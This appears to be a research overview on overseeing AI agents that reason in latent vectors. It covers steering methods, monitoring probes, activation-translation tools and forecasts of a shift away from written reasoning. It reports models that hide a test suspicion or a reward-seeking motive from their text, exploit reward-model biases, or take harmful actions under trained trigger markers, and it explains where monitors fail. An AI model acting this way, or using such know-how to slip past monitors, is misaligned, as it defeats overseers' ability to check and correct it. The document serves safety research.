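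OpenAI is already preparing to depend less on written reasoning. The monitoring system it described on 29 October first uses probes to read the model's internal activations, and then a second model reviews the conversation and the chain of thought. If the probes become good enough to replace that second step, OpenAI will have less reason to spend compute on long written reasoning.

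## Which steering methods depend on text, and on which text

If agents stopped writing out their reasoning, their overseers would lose a record they rely on heavily. But people also direct models in ways that don't use that record. A company's system prompt is part of the input, and a person rating an answer looks only at the output.

The table rates seven methods against four designs: looped models, which still write a chain of thought; continuous-thought models, which write only the answer; robots that take commands in words; and planners that work towards a photograph. "Works" means developers could use the method much as they do now, "weakened" means it would control less or need new parts, and "lost" means it has nothing to act on. Researchers have tested few of these combinations, so most cells are inferences from how the designs work.

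| Method | Text it needs | Recurrent depth | Continuous thoughts | Language-commanded robot | Planner given goal images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompts and instructions | instructions | works | works | weakened | lost |
| Training on human ratings | none, if people can judge the result | works | works | works | weakened |
| Training on written principles | the principles | works | works | weakened | lost |
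| Deliberative alignment | a written policy and written reasoning | works | weakened | weakened | lost |
| Reading the chain of thought | written reasoning | weakened | lost | weakened | lost |
| Editing activations | none, though words help in finding what to edit | works | weakened | weakened | weakened |
| Translating activations into words | none from the agent, but a model that can write | weakened | weakened | weakened | weakened |

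An agent that reasons in latent space but takes text instructions would lose one steering method outright, while one with no working text interface would lose four.

### Instructions, ratings and principles

A language model turns its system prompt into vectors in the first layer, and all later computation can use them, whether or not it produces words. A looped model can attend to the prompt on every pass, and a continuous-thought model at every thought. Coconut and CODI already attend to questions this way. But they have only answered short problems, so it is untested whether a model that reasons in vectors would follow a rule such as "never edit the tests" through hours of work.

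Robots follow text instructions less dependably, because several models follow the scene instead of the words when the scene predicts the task. The planner has no text input, and adding one would make it more like the robots.

Training on human ratings needs even less text from the agent. People compare two answers, A and B, and developers train a reward model r to predict which one they will prefer:

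P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the predicted chance that people prefer A is 73 per cent. Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring answers more likely. The formula has no term for the reasoning, and OpenAI's rule against grading chains of thought keeps even readable reasoning out of the score. A continuous-thought model could therefore learn from ratings as today's models do. People can also compare two videos of a robot arm. The planner is harder to train this way because it has a predictor and a rule that measures distance to the goal, but no policy. Developers would have to turn the ratings into an extra term in that rule.

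To steer with written principles, developers have a model judge or rewrite answers according to a list such as Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how its Claude models should behave, and then train on the results. The judge must be able to read, but it doesn't have to be the model in training, so a continuous-thought model could learn from a judge that saw only its final answers. For a robot, a principle such as "be careful around people" leaves speed and force unspecified, and the judge has to assess movement. For the planner, engineers would have to build a detector that finds each forbidden outcome in the predicted vectors, and those detectors would then steer the planner in place of the written principle.

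### Reasoning over a written policy

Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI introduced in 2024, depends on written reasoning more than any other training method in the table. Its four steps teach a model to recall the relevant policy and reason about it before answering.

1. A model receives a request together with the relevant part of a safety policy, and writes out its reasoning and an answer.
2. A second model, which also has the policy, scores these examples, and the developers discard the poor ones.
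3. The developers remove the policy from the prompts and train the model on what remains, so that it learns to recall the policy by itself.
4. In reinforcement learning, a judge with the policy scores the model's final answers without seeing its reasoning.

Suppose the policy forbids giving a customer's payment details to anyone else. The trained model might write that the person asking is not the account holder, that the rule on payment details applies, and that it should decline. A looped model could learn this in the same way. Because it does more computation before each token, it might settle on its answer before writing about the policy. That would mainly make its reasoning harder to check, with less effect on the training.

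For a continuous-thought model, developers could start from the written examples and replace the reasoning steps with vectors in stages, as Coconut does. Ramjee (2026), in *Ulterior Motives*, did something similar with GPT-2, using 12,000 short stories about social situations. Each story came with a norm, and GPT-4o wrote five reasoning steps that considered the norm and settled on an acceptable action. After vectors had replaced the steps, GPT-2 chose acceptable actions in 94.2 per cent of 1,000 new stories.

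So a model can keep the behaviour when the written deliberation is gone. But Ramjee did not compare it with a model trained only on the answers, and Coconut's staged training has produced good results elsewhere that did not depend on its continuous thoughts. It is therefore unclear from the 94.2 per cent whether the model still used the norm or had only learned what acceptable answers look like. That difference would affect its answers in cases unlike the training stories, and preparing models for such cases is the main reason to teach them to reason about a policy.

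A robot's language planner could learn to reason about a policy in words, but the network that moves the arm would still receive only the resulting instruction or a vector.

### Decoding thoughts that nobody wrote down

Continuous-thought models don't write out their chain of thought, so researchers have looked for ways to recover it. In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) tried this on Coconut and CODI, both built on the smallest GPT-2 model.

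They first checked whether the models needed their thoughts by stopping the latent phase after zero to five of the usual six. As in the tests by Aswal and colleagues, the thoughts mattered only on arithmetic, where the models typically settled on an answer after half to two-thirds of them. A model that wrote out its steps needed nearly all of them. The decoding test therefore used only the arithmetic problems.

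Dilgren and Wiegreffe multiplied each of Coconut's thoughts by the table the model uses to score tokens, and listed the ten highest-scoring tokens for each thought. In one problem, Carmen takes 10 minutes to solve a crossword and 5 to solve a sudoku, and she solves 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus. Her total time is (10 × 3) + (5 × 8) = 30 + 40 = 70 minutes. The top token was 30 at one thought, 40 at a later one and 70 at the last.

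The automated search started from the answer and looked for 30 and 40 among the top ten at earlier positions, then looked at still earlier positions for the numbers used to compute them. A solution counted as found only if every number appeared in the right order, though numbers in the question could stand in for missing ones.

| Arithmetic problems | Coconut | CODI |
|---|---|---|
| Valid solution found, correct answers | 93% | 71% |
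| Same, without using numbers from the question | 65% | 8% |
| Best of five solutions to other problems found, correct answers | 7% | 2% |
| Valid solution found, wrong answers | 36% | 24% |
| Valid solution found, correct answers needing two steps | 99% | 85% |
| Valid solution found, correct answers needing five steps | 38% | 20% |

The control in the third row shows that a search would not find just any solution in the top-ten lists. Dilgren and Wiegreffe conclude that when these models are right, they mostly follow the steps a person would expect. They treat their rates as a lower bound, because the search also fails when a model takes a valid route missing from the list or represents a number that takes several tokens to write.

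The method is seriously limited for oversight because it needs the right solution in advance. In the fourth row, the search looked for the correct solution even though the model had answered wrongly, so it could not show what the model had done wrong. A person reading a written chain can see that it adds where it should multiply, without knowing the answer beforehand. Coconut and CODI also learned from written solutions, which encouraged vectors that stay close to words. A model that had learned to reason in vectors by trial and error might not store anything that resembles a written step. The five-step results rest on only 13 correct answers from Coconut and 20 from CODI, but the decline begins at three steps in both models.

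A monitor that can classify a thought may not need to read it. Ramjee tested this by training the same model using two artificial markers that could appear in the prompt. With the first marker alone, the model learned from chains that considered deceiving or harming someone but ended acceptably. With both markers, it learned from the same kind of chain followed by a harmful action. The second marker alone changed nothing. With both markers, the share of harmful actions rose to 87.6 per cent, while in each of the other three conditions more than 91 per cent of actions were acceptable.

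Ramjee then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of a vector's entries, for each of the six thoughts:

p(bad reasoning) = σ(w · z + b)

Here z is the thought, w and b are learned, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. Ramjee trained the probes to separate prompts with both markers from prompts with only the second, then tested whether they could separate prompts with only the first marker from prompts with neither, where the answers look alike. The probe on the first thought was right 89.4 per cent of the time, and accuracy fell with each later thought, to 58.3 per cent on the sixth. Guessing would score 50 per cent. Ramjee recommends that monitors look at early thoughts.

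The experiment has a weakness that Ramjee does not discuss. In both training and testing, only one side of the comparison contains the first marker. A probe could score well by detecting traces of that marker in the first thought, and those traces would fade over later thoughts just as the accuracy did. Adding a second marker, never paired with bad reasoning, would have shown whether the probe was detecting the marker or the bad reasoning. Ramjee does note that the model is tiny and that the bad reasoning was introduced deliberately, so naturally occurring cases may look different.

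### Translating activations into words

An activation is a vector that a network computes while processing an input. Researchers have developed better tools for reading activations in ordinary language models than anyone has applied to continuous thoughts.

One such tool comes from Anthropic. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a language model together. The first, the verbaliser, takes a single activation h and writes a description z of up to about 500 tokens. The second, the reconstructor R, reads only the description and tries to reproduce the activation. Training reduces

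loss = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

The team measures success by the share of the variation in activations that the reconstruction captures:

variance explained = 1 − loss / average of ‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average activation, so a reconstructor that always output the average would score 0 and a perfect one would score 1. The Claude versions scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

This objective does not require readable English, and the two copies could have developed a private code. To prevent that, the team started both on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. In some early runs without this step, the text became garbled while the reconstruction improved. The team also tested the finished system for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. None of these changes lowered the score much.

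The descriptions helped the team fix a fault that the model's text did not explain. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned the foreign language well before the model wrote any of it, as if the model had taken the user for a non-native speaker. The team suspected that some training examples had translated prompts but responses in the original language, and found such examples when they searched the data.

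Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also looked for signs that Opus 4.6 had recognised a test. They translated 50 randomly chosen tokens per transcript and flagged the transcript if any description referred to an evaluation. They flagged more than 5 per cent of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never wrote that it suspected a test. They also flagged two of 50 transcripts from Anthropic's own coding work, both conversations about designing evaluations. The model's true belief cannot be observed, so the team checked that the measure moved as expected. It rose when they pushed the activations towards test awareness and tended to fall when they made the prompts more realistic. On one evaluation the method did worse than reading the text, because the 50 tokens missed the passage where the model wrote that it suspected a test.

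The translations are often wrong in their details. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* gives accuracy of about 64 per cent for general topics and 24 per cent for specific quotes or numbers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise readers to look for themes that recur across neighbouring tokens. They also had AI agents investigate a model that other researchers had trained to exploit known biases in reward models, such as by adding chocolate to recipes. According to The Decoder, agents without access to the training data identified the cause of its behaviour in 12 per cent of runs when they could use the translations, and almost never with the other tools. The result depended on which layer the team translated. Translations of a layer two-thirds of the way through the model mentioned individual biases but not the idea that connected them.

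Translation also takes a lot of computation. At 500 tokens per activation, describing every token of a 2,000-token answer would take a million tokens. The team considers it impractical for transcripts beyond about 10,000 tokens. A continuous-thought model might take less computation to translate, since describing six thoughts would take only 3,000 tokens. But each thought would have to hold more information, and nobody knows whether the verbaliser could put it into words. The team says some information in activations may be "unverbalizable".

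This method only partly suits robot models. The verbaliser starts as a copy of the model it describes, so that model has to be able to generate text. A robot's language backbone might qualify, but the network that produces its movements would not. V-JEPA 2 cannot generate text, although the version connected to a language model would be a starting point.

### Words a model could say but doesn't

In July 2026 Anthropic researchers described a cheaper way to read activations, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For each layer, they measured how a small change to an activation there alters the model's final vectors at the same position and later ones, and averaged the result over 1,000 prompts:

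J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

word scores = softmax(W · norm(J h))

W is the table that scores tokens, and norm is the model's usual rescaling step. The result is a ranked list of words that the activation tends to make the model output, now or later, across many contexts. Dilgren and Wiegreffe's decoding is the same calculation without J, which is reasonable for vectors from the last layer but gives poor results on earlier ones.

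When Claude Opus 4.5 received "(4 + 17) * 2 + 7 =", the method's lists showed 21, then 42, then 49 at successive layers, although the model wrote only 49. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an outside explanation of the method, reproduces a small example on an open model. The method finds only concepts that fit in a single token, and its readings from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise.

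The researchers then removed the ten strongest of these word-like components at every token across a band of layers, excluding those for words the model was about to write. Claude Sonnet 4.5 still did nearly as well at answering multiple-choice knowledge questions and judging whether a sentence was positive or negative. With the heaviest removal, its accuracy on questions that need an unspoken intermediate step fell almost to zero. Anthropic wrote in its summary that Claude still interacted normally but lost its higher-order functions.

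Grade-school maths held up much better when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. The researchers attribute this to the written steps holding results the model would otherwise have to keep in its activations. If so, a model that wrote less would rely more on these internal words, and tools for reading them would matter more. It is uncertain whether the words would still be there, because every model in the study had learned from text and had to be able to say what it computed. A model trained for long periods on vectors alone would have less need to store its steps as words.

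The same experiments show that variance explained is a poor guide to what a translation has missed. The word-like components never made up more than 10 per cent of the variance in activations, yet multi-step reasoning depended mostly on them. A translation could explain 70 per cent of the variance and still leave them out.

### Editing activations

To steer a model by its activations, researchers add a vector v to an activation while the model runs:

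h ← h + α v

Activation steering adds a vector v to a model's activations, scaled by a number α that sets the strength. Researchers often compute v as the difference between the model's average activations on two sets of prompts, such as prompts that mention a test and matched prompts that do not. Steering this way needs no text from the agent, only a way to find the right vector.

Researchers can make a steering vector by translating a model's activations into text, editing the text and translating it back. When Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the description of its activations at the end of that line showed that it planned to rhyme with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote the description to be about a mouse, turned both versions back into activations and used the difference as the steering vector. The edit succeeded only about half the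 time, usually by switching the rhyme to "mouse" or "house", and some lines came out odd.

The July researchers swapped individual words instead. To say how many legs the animal that spins webs has, a model has to work out "spider" without writing it. When the researchers replaced the component for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Over 50 questions of this kind, the swap produced the intended answer in 54 per cent of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

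In a control on 90 questions, the researchers tested where the effect comes from by building a representation of the unspoken concept with another method and splitting it into its word-like part and the remainder. Swapping the word-like part changed the answer in 61 per cent of trials. Swapping the remainder, which held most of the variation, changed it in 28 per cent. That fell to 6 per cent when they stopped the remainder from influencing the word-like part.

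These edits can change how a model reports on something or reasons about it without changing a practised skill that uses the same information. When a model was given a passage in Spanish, an edit that swapped "Spanish" for "French" changed its answer about which language it was reading, and made it name Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez as an author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Moving an arm may be more like continuing a passage than answering a question about it, which is one reason to expect such edits to be less effective in robots.

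The closest evidence that continuous thoughts can be steered is that copying whole thoughts between arithmetic problems changed the answers. Ramjee demonstrated only detection and lists steering with the same vectors as future work. In a looped model, the edit itself is no harder, but researchers would have to choose which pass to change. In the planner, engineers could change the goal vector or add a penalty to the distance rule, but they would have to find the right direction from example images, without words to search by.

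Anthropic's researchers also used writing to change what a model computes without writing it out. They had Claude Haiku 4.5 work on 10,000 tasks from the environments used to train Claude, and interrupted each one at a random point with a question, such as whether it should be thinking about any principles. The model was shown 20 principles from Anthropic's constitution and wrote a reflection of two to four paragraphs. The researchers then removed the principles and trained the model on the reflections alone.

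Haiku 4.5 afterwards behaved better on tasks where nobody interrupted it, although the training had never rewarded it for changing how it did them. Words such as "ethical" and "honest" appeared among its internal words during these tasks, and removing them largely undid the improvement. This is the best evidence so far that written principles can shape reasoning that a model doesn't write down. The evidence comes from an ordinary transformer, and the method only works if the model can stop and write about what it is doing, which a continuous-thought model could do but a goal-image planner could not.

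### Whether anyone could check that a model follows its instructions

People who are relaxed about latent reasoning point out that the agent's instructions and actions stay readable. A developer can still write "never edit the tests" and see every file the agent changed. The software can block a forbidden command whatever reasoning led to it. For instructions like these, checking what the agent does is enough, and often more reliable than checking its reasoning.

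Other instructions concern the agent's reasons. Suppose the programmer tells the agent to calculate tax the way the law requires, and not to write code just to pass the test. The agent might make the same one-line edit, rounding tax on the total, for either reason, and the test would pass. If it was only trying to pass the test, any error might appear only later, on an invoice the test did not cover. The agent's written reasoning might have mentioned the law or only the test. Without that reasoning, the programmer has to think of more invoices to try.

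A user may see that a model ignored an instruction but be unable to tell from its text why. In an experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, a user asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, while a line in the system prompt showed that even numbers earned a reward. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Without that line, it always gave an odd number. When the researchers edited the model's activations so that "reward" became "penalty", it gave odd numbers much more often. The effect was fragile, and the team could not reproduce it through the public version of the model.

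That result also supports the main reply to this worry, that chains of thought were never complete records. Opus 4.6 can reason in text, but its text still left out the reward, and in seven evaluations it left out the model's suspicion that it was being tested. Papers by Ramjee and by Dilgren and Wiegreffe cite earlier studies in which models gave plausible explanations that did not match how they had reached their answers. Researchers have also found models whose written reasoning did not match what they then did, or omitted an aim that showed up in their activations. On this view, a move to vectors would remove a partial record that people already had to supplement with tests and with tools that read activations.

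The reply is sound for short steps, which a model can take in its activations whether or not it also writes, but much weaker for long ones. When the July researchers suppressed the internal words, written steps kept the maths scores up, so in that case the model was doing part of the calculation in the text. Longer written chains are also easier to monitor, while latent thoughts get harder to decode with length, even when the search already has the solutions to compare them with. Seddik and Fard point out that latent methods often stay just as accurate when a model bypasses its latent thoughts, so good answers would not show whether the vectors still contained the reasoning.

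A developer who adopted latent reasoning today could still give instructions in words and train on ratings of the results. But to detect when the agent broke a rule about how to reach those results, the developer would have to examine the vectors, using tools that have only been shown to work on models that also write.

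## Forecasts of a shift, and how to estimate its probability

How soon developers will need tools for reading vectors depends on when, or whether, the leading models stop writing out their reasoning. Several forecasters have given dates or probabilities for this, but the dates differ by years, partly because the forecasters are predicting different events.

### What each forecast counts as a shift

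*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and other forecasters published in 2025, puts the shift in March 2027. Automated researchers at a fictional company add a "higher-bandwidth thought process" to their model's chain of thought by letting the model pass vectors back to itself and store memory as vectors. The model keeps its written scratchpad, so the shift in this scenario is to a mixture of written and latent reasoning.

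An early critic replied that recurrence comparable to a human brain's would take a breakthrough at least as large as the transformer. *My AI Predictions for 2027* forecast that language models would still reason in text that year, and that people would broadly agree they were plateauing. The plateau forecast already looks doubtful after GPT-6 Astra.

The scenario's forecasters have since revised their dates for a different milestone, the "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply. According to FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026), their median dates moved later during 2025, and then Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland moved theirs earlier again in the first months of 2026. Kokotajlo has also suggested a chance of perhaps 8 per cent a year of a breakthrough, such as neuralese or online learning, that would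 lead to superhuman coders within a year or two. Over the four years from 2027 to 2030, that compounds to

1 − 0.92⁴ ≈ 28 per cent

and neuralese is only one of the breakthroughs he had in mind. His colleague Thomas Larsen took the first report of Astra's looping, before Pachocki clarified its depth, as a sign that events were running ahead of the scenario.

In August 2025, the median answer to *When will an AI model using neuralese recurrence be first released* (2025), a question on the forecasting website Metaculus, was June 2027, and the middle half of the distribution ran from September 2026 to September 2028. By November, the median had moved to December 2027, and the number of forecasters had grown from 13 to 49.

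Manifold, where people bet play money, has several markets on the subject. *By which date will the state-of-the-art LLM use latent space to reason* is about the single best model, while *By what date will at least one SOTA reasoning model use neuralese* is about any of the top three to five. *Will a SotA AI model be trained to think in "neuralese"* (2025) takes its question from Scott Alexander's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* on Astral Codex Ten. The safety researcher Fabien Roger wrote *Will early transformative AIs primarily use text*, which has no fixed date and is about the first AI system that speeds up AI progress 30-fold.

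| Forecast | What counts as a shift | Date or probability | Would Astra's reported looping count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | vectors passed back alongside text, plus vector memory | March 2027 | no |
| Manifold, best model (April 2026) | the same weights process a vector again before any token comes out | 39% by January 2027, 57% by 2028, 65% by 2029 | yes |
| Manifold, any leading model (December 2025) | vectors can go round an arbitrary number of times without becoming tokens | 38% by January 2027, 54% by 2028, 87% by 2030 | probably not, if the number of passes is fixed |
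| Manifold, neuralese by 2030 (February 2026) | people cannot follow the model's thinking, even if it began as ordinary text | 70% by the end of 2030 | no, since people can still mostly follow it |
| Manifold, Roger's question (December 2025) | a main test is more than 100,000 serial operations without text | 53% | no |

If the reports about Astra are right, the event in the second row has already happened, even though Astra still writes out its long reasoning. Roger's threshold is at the other extreme. He estimates that one forward pass of GPT-3 takes about 400 serial operations, so a model of that depth could loop 250 times before each token and still count as using text.

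Very few people set these prices. Two traders had bet on Manifold's *By what date will all SOTA reasoning models use neuralese*, which stood at 55 per cent for January 2028. The price for at least one leading model doing so by the same date was one point lower, which is impossible if both prices are probabilities, because all the models can't be more likely to switch than at least one of them. For January 2027, the prices were 34 per cent for all models and 38 per cent for at least one, which would mean that the whole industry would almost certainly follow the first company within months. The Aether post on the thirteen arguments gave no probability, but was slightly more optimistic than Roger's traders that developers would stick with transformers.

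At the World Economic Forum in January 2025, LeCun forecast that a new architecture would replace the current kind of language model as the central component of AI systems in three to five years, between 2028 and 2030. A system that planned with a world model and kept a small language model to interpret requests would fit his forecast, so agents could still take instructions in words if he is right.

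### How long earlier changes took

Mixture-of-experts, a design in which each token uses only part of a model's weights, spread slowly. Google researchers published the modern version in January 2017, and Google announced in February 2024 that Gemini 1.5 used it. Based on the public record, the lag was up to seven years, though other companies may have adopted the design earlier without saying so.

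Reasoning models spread much faster. OpenAI released the first ones in September 2024, about 15 months after an internal project convinced it that it could scale them up. By the end of March 2025, Google's reasoning model Gemini 2.5 Pro had taken the lead on Epoch AI's index of overall capability. Since the first reasoning models appeared, the best score on that index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without such reasoning, so a company that held back would have fallen behind quickly.

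Recurrent depth went from Geiping and colleagues' February 2025 paper to The Information's report about Astra in about 19 months, although researchers had been studying looped transformers since 2023. Two years after the Coconut paper, no leading company is known to have used continuous thoughts in a released model.

To be in the best agents by the end of 2030, a method that spreads as fast as recurrent depth did would have to be public by about May 2029. One that spreads as slowly as mixture-of-experts did would have to have been public by the end of 2023, a year before Coconut. But a lab could also develop a method privately and use it without publishing it first.

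These lags can't show how likely a shift is, because they only include changes that succeeded. They leave out recurrent language models, for example, which researchers have studied for decades without getting one to work at scale. The lags do suggest that adoption would be quick if latent reasoning gave as large a gain as written reasoning did, but the published savings from looping are far smaller than that.

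### An estimate for the end of 2030

The estimate below is for the few most capable general-purpose agents on 31 December 2030, ranked, as they are now, mainly by their work at a computer. An agent counts as reasoning in latent space if most of its long reasoning passes the Aether post's threshold for neuralese, 10,000 heavy operations with no readable step. By this definition, GPT-6 Astra reasons in text.

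Three probabilities determine the result:

- A: an architecture not built on a language model leads.
- B: if so, it has no working way to take instructions in language.
- C: if language models still lead, they reason mostly in latent space.

The three end states then follow:

P(reasons in text) = (1 − A) × (1 − C)

P(reasons in latent space, takes text instructions) = (1 − A) × C + A × (1 − B)

P(no working text interface) = A × B

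The second line has two parts because a world-model planner that accepts written goals would end up in the same state as a language model that reasons in vectors. The third line leaves out language models that stop following written instructions, since companies would have little reason to sell them.

All the numbers below are illustrative. I set A at 8 per cent because latent planners have so far handled only short physical tasks, and newcomers take time to catch up with the leading labs. FutureSearch's median forecast has Thinking Machines, a well-equipped newer company, entering the top five AI labs in January 2032. That company builds language models, so a start-up with an unproven architecture would probably need longer. But Google and Meta also develop world models, and could switch sooner if one started to outperform language-based agents.

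The closest market price is a poor guide to the probability of A. In February 2026, a Manifold market on when no leading general-purpose system would be a reasoning language model stood at 17 per cent for January 2027 and 59 per cent for January 2030, with two traders. It would also resolve yes if language models stopped using extra computation to reason. Two months earlier, traders in Manifold's *SOTA AI at EOY 2026 a reasoning model* had put the chance that no leading system would be a reasoning language model at the end of 2026 at only 6 per cent, even though that market defined a reasoning language model more strictly.

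I set B as low as 10 per cent because the teams building latent planners want to add language, and customers need some way to say what they want. B is above zero mainly because several robot models accept sentences but then act according to the scene.

For C, two things would have to happen. Someone would have to find a method that gives a large gain on long tasks early enough to spread by 2030, which I put at 45 per cent. Leading developers would then have to adopt it even though it would cost them their best monitoring tool, which I put at 65 per cent:

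C = 0.45 × 0.65 ≈ 0.3

The chance of adoption is fairly high because rivals would probably follow any company that gained a clear lead this way.

With these numbers, the chance of losing the text interface is 0.08 × 0.10 = 0.008, or 0.8 per cent. The table changes one probability at a time.

| Case | Reasons in text | Latent reasoning, text instructions | No working text interface |
|---|---|---|---|
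| A = 8%, B = 10%, C = 30% | 64.4% | 34.8% | 0.8% |
| A = 3% | 67.9% | 31.8% | 0.3% |
| A = 20% | 56.0% | 42.0% | 2.0% |
| B = 2% | 64.4% | 35.4% | 0.2% |
| B = 30% | 64.4% | 33.2% | 2.4% |
| C = 15% | 78.2% | 21.0% | 0.8% |
| C = 50% | 46.0% | 53.2% | 0.8% |

C matters most for whether agents reason in text or in vectors, but it has no effect on whether they lose the text interface. B matters slightly more than A for the text interface, because I am less sure of B. No leading latent planner exists, so nobody has tested how well one would follow instructions. But even if such a planner were certain to take no language, A would limit the chance of losing the text interface to 8 per cent.

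Moving all three probabilities within the limits in the table gives these ranges for the end of 2030, which are this reference's own judgement:

- Agents that reason in text: 40 to 80 per cent.
- Agents that reason in latent space but take text instructions: 20 to 60 per cent.
- Agents with no working text interface: from about 0.1 to 6 per cent, most likely around 1 per cent.

The first two ranges are wide because nearly all the evidence that would settle C is inside a few companies. A few executives could also decide whether to adopt, and their choices are hard to forecast from benchmark results. The last range is narrow in percentage points but spans a factor of about 60, because it comes from multiplying two small probabilities that nobody has measured.

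My central estimate for latent reasoning is well below the Manifold prices for 2030, mostly because the definitions differ. A single leading model with open-ended recurrence would be enough for one market, and written reasoning that had become unreadable would be enough for another, but neither would be enough here. So an agent in the top group could still write reasoning that its overseers learn little from.
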